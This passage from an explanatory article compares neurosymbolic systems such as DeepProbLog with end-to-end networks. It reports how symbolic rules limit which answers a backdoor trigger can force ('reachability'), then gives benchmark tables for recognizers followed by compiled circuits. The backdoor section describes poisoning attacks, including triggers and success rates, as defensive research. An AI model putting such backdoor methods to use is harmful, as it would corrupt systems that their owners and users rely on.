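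When the attacker wanted the answer 13, the backdoor never worked in DeepProbLog, because no two digits have a product of 13. In the neural system, it worked 60% to 89% of the time with the three effective kinds of trigger. When the attacker wanted 0, DeepProbLog gave no protection. The backdoor worked more than 90% of the time, because zero times anything is zero and the network only had to learn to read any image with the trigger as a 0.

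Corallo and colleagues call this property *reachability*. It is the largest share of cases in which the attacker can get the chosen answer by making the network report one particular concept. For a sum of 9, it is about 10%, because reading the image as a 4 gives 9 only if the other number is 5. The backdoor's measured success rate for that target was also about 10%. In a clothing task, the rules only required two items to suit the same season and different parts of the body, so a bag was compatible with nine of the ten possible items. A backdoor that made the system answer "bag" succeeded 82% of the time.

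Before training, a reviewer can use the rules and the likely inputs to work out which answers are reachable, which isn't possible for an end-to-end system. But the rules protect only against answers they make hard to derive. The network still learns the trigger, and an attacker who will accept any wrong answer can usually get one. The braking car lacks this protection because all its concepts come from the camera image and both of its actions are derivable.

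### A recognizer followed by code

None of these experiments includes the competitor that is hardest to beat, a separately trained recognizer followed by ordinary code. *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?* (Chen, Vergari and Zhao, 2026) comes closest. In its system, a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, names the digits or shapes in an image, and a compiled circuit applies the rule to those names. No training signal passes through the circuit, and it receives definite symbols instead of probabilities, so a few lines of Python would give the same answers.

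The baseline was the same model trained end to end to give the answer directly, with the rule stated in words in the prompt. Training used only the smallest images, with three-digit numbers or three objects, while the tests also included larger images. The rules were addition, parity (whether the number of ones is odd) and a check that all objects of the same shape have the same color. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

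| Task | System | 3 (as in training) | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | trained end to end | 79.7 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| | untrained recognizer + circuit | 54.6 | 57.8 | 52.1 |
| | recognizer trained on labels + circuit | 86.5 | 68.3 | 53.1 |
| Parity | trained end to end | 99.8 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| | untrained recognizer + circuit | 97.4 | 72.8 | 60.3 |
| | recognizer trained on labels + circuit | 99.8 | 90.5 | 83.8 |
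| Shapes and colors | trained end to end | 100.0 | 64.3 | 57.8 |
| | untrained recognizer + circuit | 96.0 | 90.0 | 92.2 |
| | recognizer trained on labels + circuit | 100.0 | 99.2 | 97.4 |

The end-to-end model performed well at the size it was trained on, but its accuracy collapsed at larger sizes. On five-digit parity, it did no better than guessing, which is right about half the time. With a recognizer trained on concept labels, the circuit matched or beat the end-to-end model even at the training size. The remaining addition errors came from misread numbers, since the sum was correct exactly as often as the recognizer read both numbers correctly. When Chen and colleagues kept the untrained recognizer but used a language model for the addition, accuracy on seven-digit numbers dropped from 52.1% to 30.7%.

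The main experiments used a small model from early 2025 with seven billion parameters. Larger versions recognized objects better. Without a circuit, the largest were also better at addition and the shape task, but not at parity. Today's best models are far stronger, so the gaps are probably not the same size for them.

Separately built recognizers can also be more robust to noise than ones that learn through a program. When Stein and colleagues added a little noise to the images, the trained systems lost 21 percentage points on handwritten formulas and 11 on leaves, while prompted models followed by a program lost 6 on each. The trained systems still scored higher on both tasks because they had started much higher.

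The measurements support using a program where the rules are exact and the task has many combinations, as in arithmetic. They give little reason to expect a gain from rules that describe what a cat or a leaf tends to look like. They show that the program has to be differentiable only where concept labels are missing and no pretrained model can supply the concepts. In the one direct comparison, on the dashcam frames of BDD-OIA, a differentiable program predicted actions better and a separately trained extractor predicted concepts better. None of these studies attacked both kinds of system using the same image network and the same rules, and a developer choosing between them would need that experiment most.
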